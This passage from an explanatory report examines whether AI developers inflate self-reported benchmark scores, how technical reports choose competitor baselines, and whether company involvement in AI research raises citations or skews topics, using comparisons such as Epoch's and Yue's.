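| Mistral Large | 48.6, from an outside tester whose result Mistral endorsed | 51.3 | −2.7 |

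None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch concludes that systematic exaggeration is rare. This is good evidence against large exaggerations on this test but weaker evidence against small ones, because Epoch would have detected an inflated score only if it was about 4 to 6 points too high. Six of the seven companies that reported their own scores gave a higher figure than Epoch's, and the average gap for all seven was 1.1 points. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in eight. Maverick had the largest gap, 2.8 points, which is minor compared with the 30 places between its two versions on Chatbot Arena.

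A larger comparison, with data up to March 2026, found an even smaller gap, with developers' scores averaging about 0.2 points higher than independent scores for the same model and test. *How We Built This* describes how the project used language models to match the scores. However, only 15 tests had enough data. The project also excluded pairs with extremely large gaps to keep typing errors from distorting the average, but this could also have removed the worst exaggerations. Gaps of this size can easily arise without bias, since testers make many small choices that affect a score, as Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* points out.

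Neither comparison would expose a model trained on the test questions, or a developer that published only its best scores.

Developers also choose which scores to print beside their own. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download. In eight, the developers had rerun the competing models under the same conditions as their own. In 22, they had copied some or all of the competitors' scores from other reports. Copying can make the new model look better or worse than it should, though it is sometimes the only option because the other model is unavailable. But if the developers don't say which scores they copied, readers can't tell whether a gap comes from the models or from how they were tested. Only eight of the 40 reports included any evaluation by a third party.

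### Resources, topics and publication bias

Yue (2023), in *I, Google*, found that papers at leading AI conferences averaged 115 citations if a company was involved and 38 if not. Company papers might be cited more because companies have better resources or better researchers, or because they work on more popular topics.

Yue separated these explanations by studying 3,965 people who worked for a company and a university at the same time. Comparing the papers each person wrote with their company team and their university team removes most of the difference in talent. In this comparison, company involvement raised citations by 12% to 44%, which would increase 38 to between 43 and 55. Most of the original gap therefore exists because companies hire people whose work attracts citations anyway. Resources probably explain much of the rest, since the benefit was greater at companies that published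 more research.

This makes it unlikely that publicity or exaggeration accounts for most of the difference. But citations measure attention, and a paper with a weak baseline can be cited as often as a sound one. More people are likely to build on a misleading company paper than on a misleading paper from elsewhere.

The same researchers also wrote more about language processing and engineering with their company teams, and less about medicine, biochemistry and physics. This comparison is stronger evidence of company influence than the social media study, because it covers the same people in both settings. It isn't conclusive, because a researcher with two employers may take each project to the team that is more interested in it.

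Journals' general preference for positive results is harder to rule out as an explanation. Company papers on AI might look too good only because all AI papers do. In medicine, Cochrane's comparison with independent studies found a ratio of 1.27, which a bias affecting both groups equally could not have produced. None of the AI studies makes this comparison, so they cannot show whether company papers are more biased than others.

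Somebody could test this with Yue's method, by counting how often the same researchers' papers with each team favour the company's products. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest a similar comparison of researchers' work before and after they join a company. Finding enough papers that test a named product would be hard, because many AI papers propose a method that the company may never sell.
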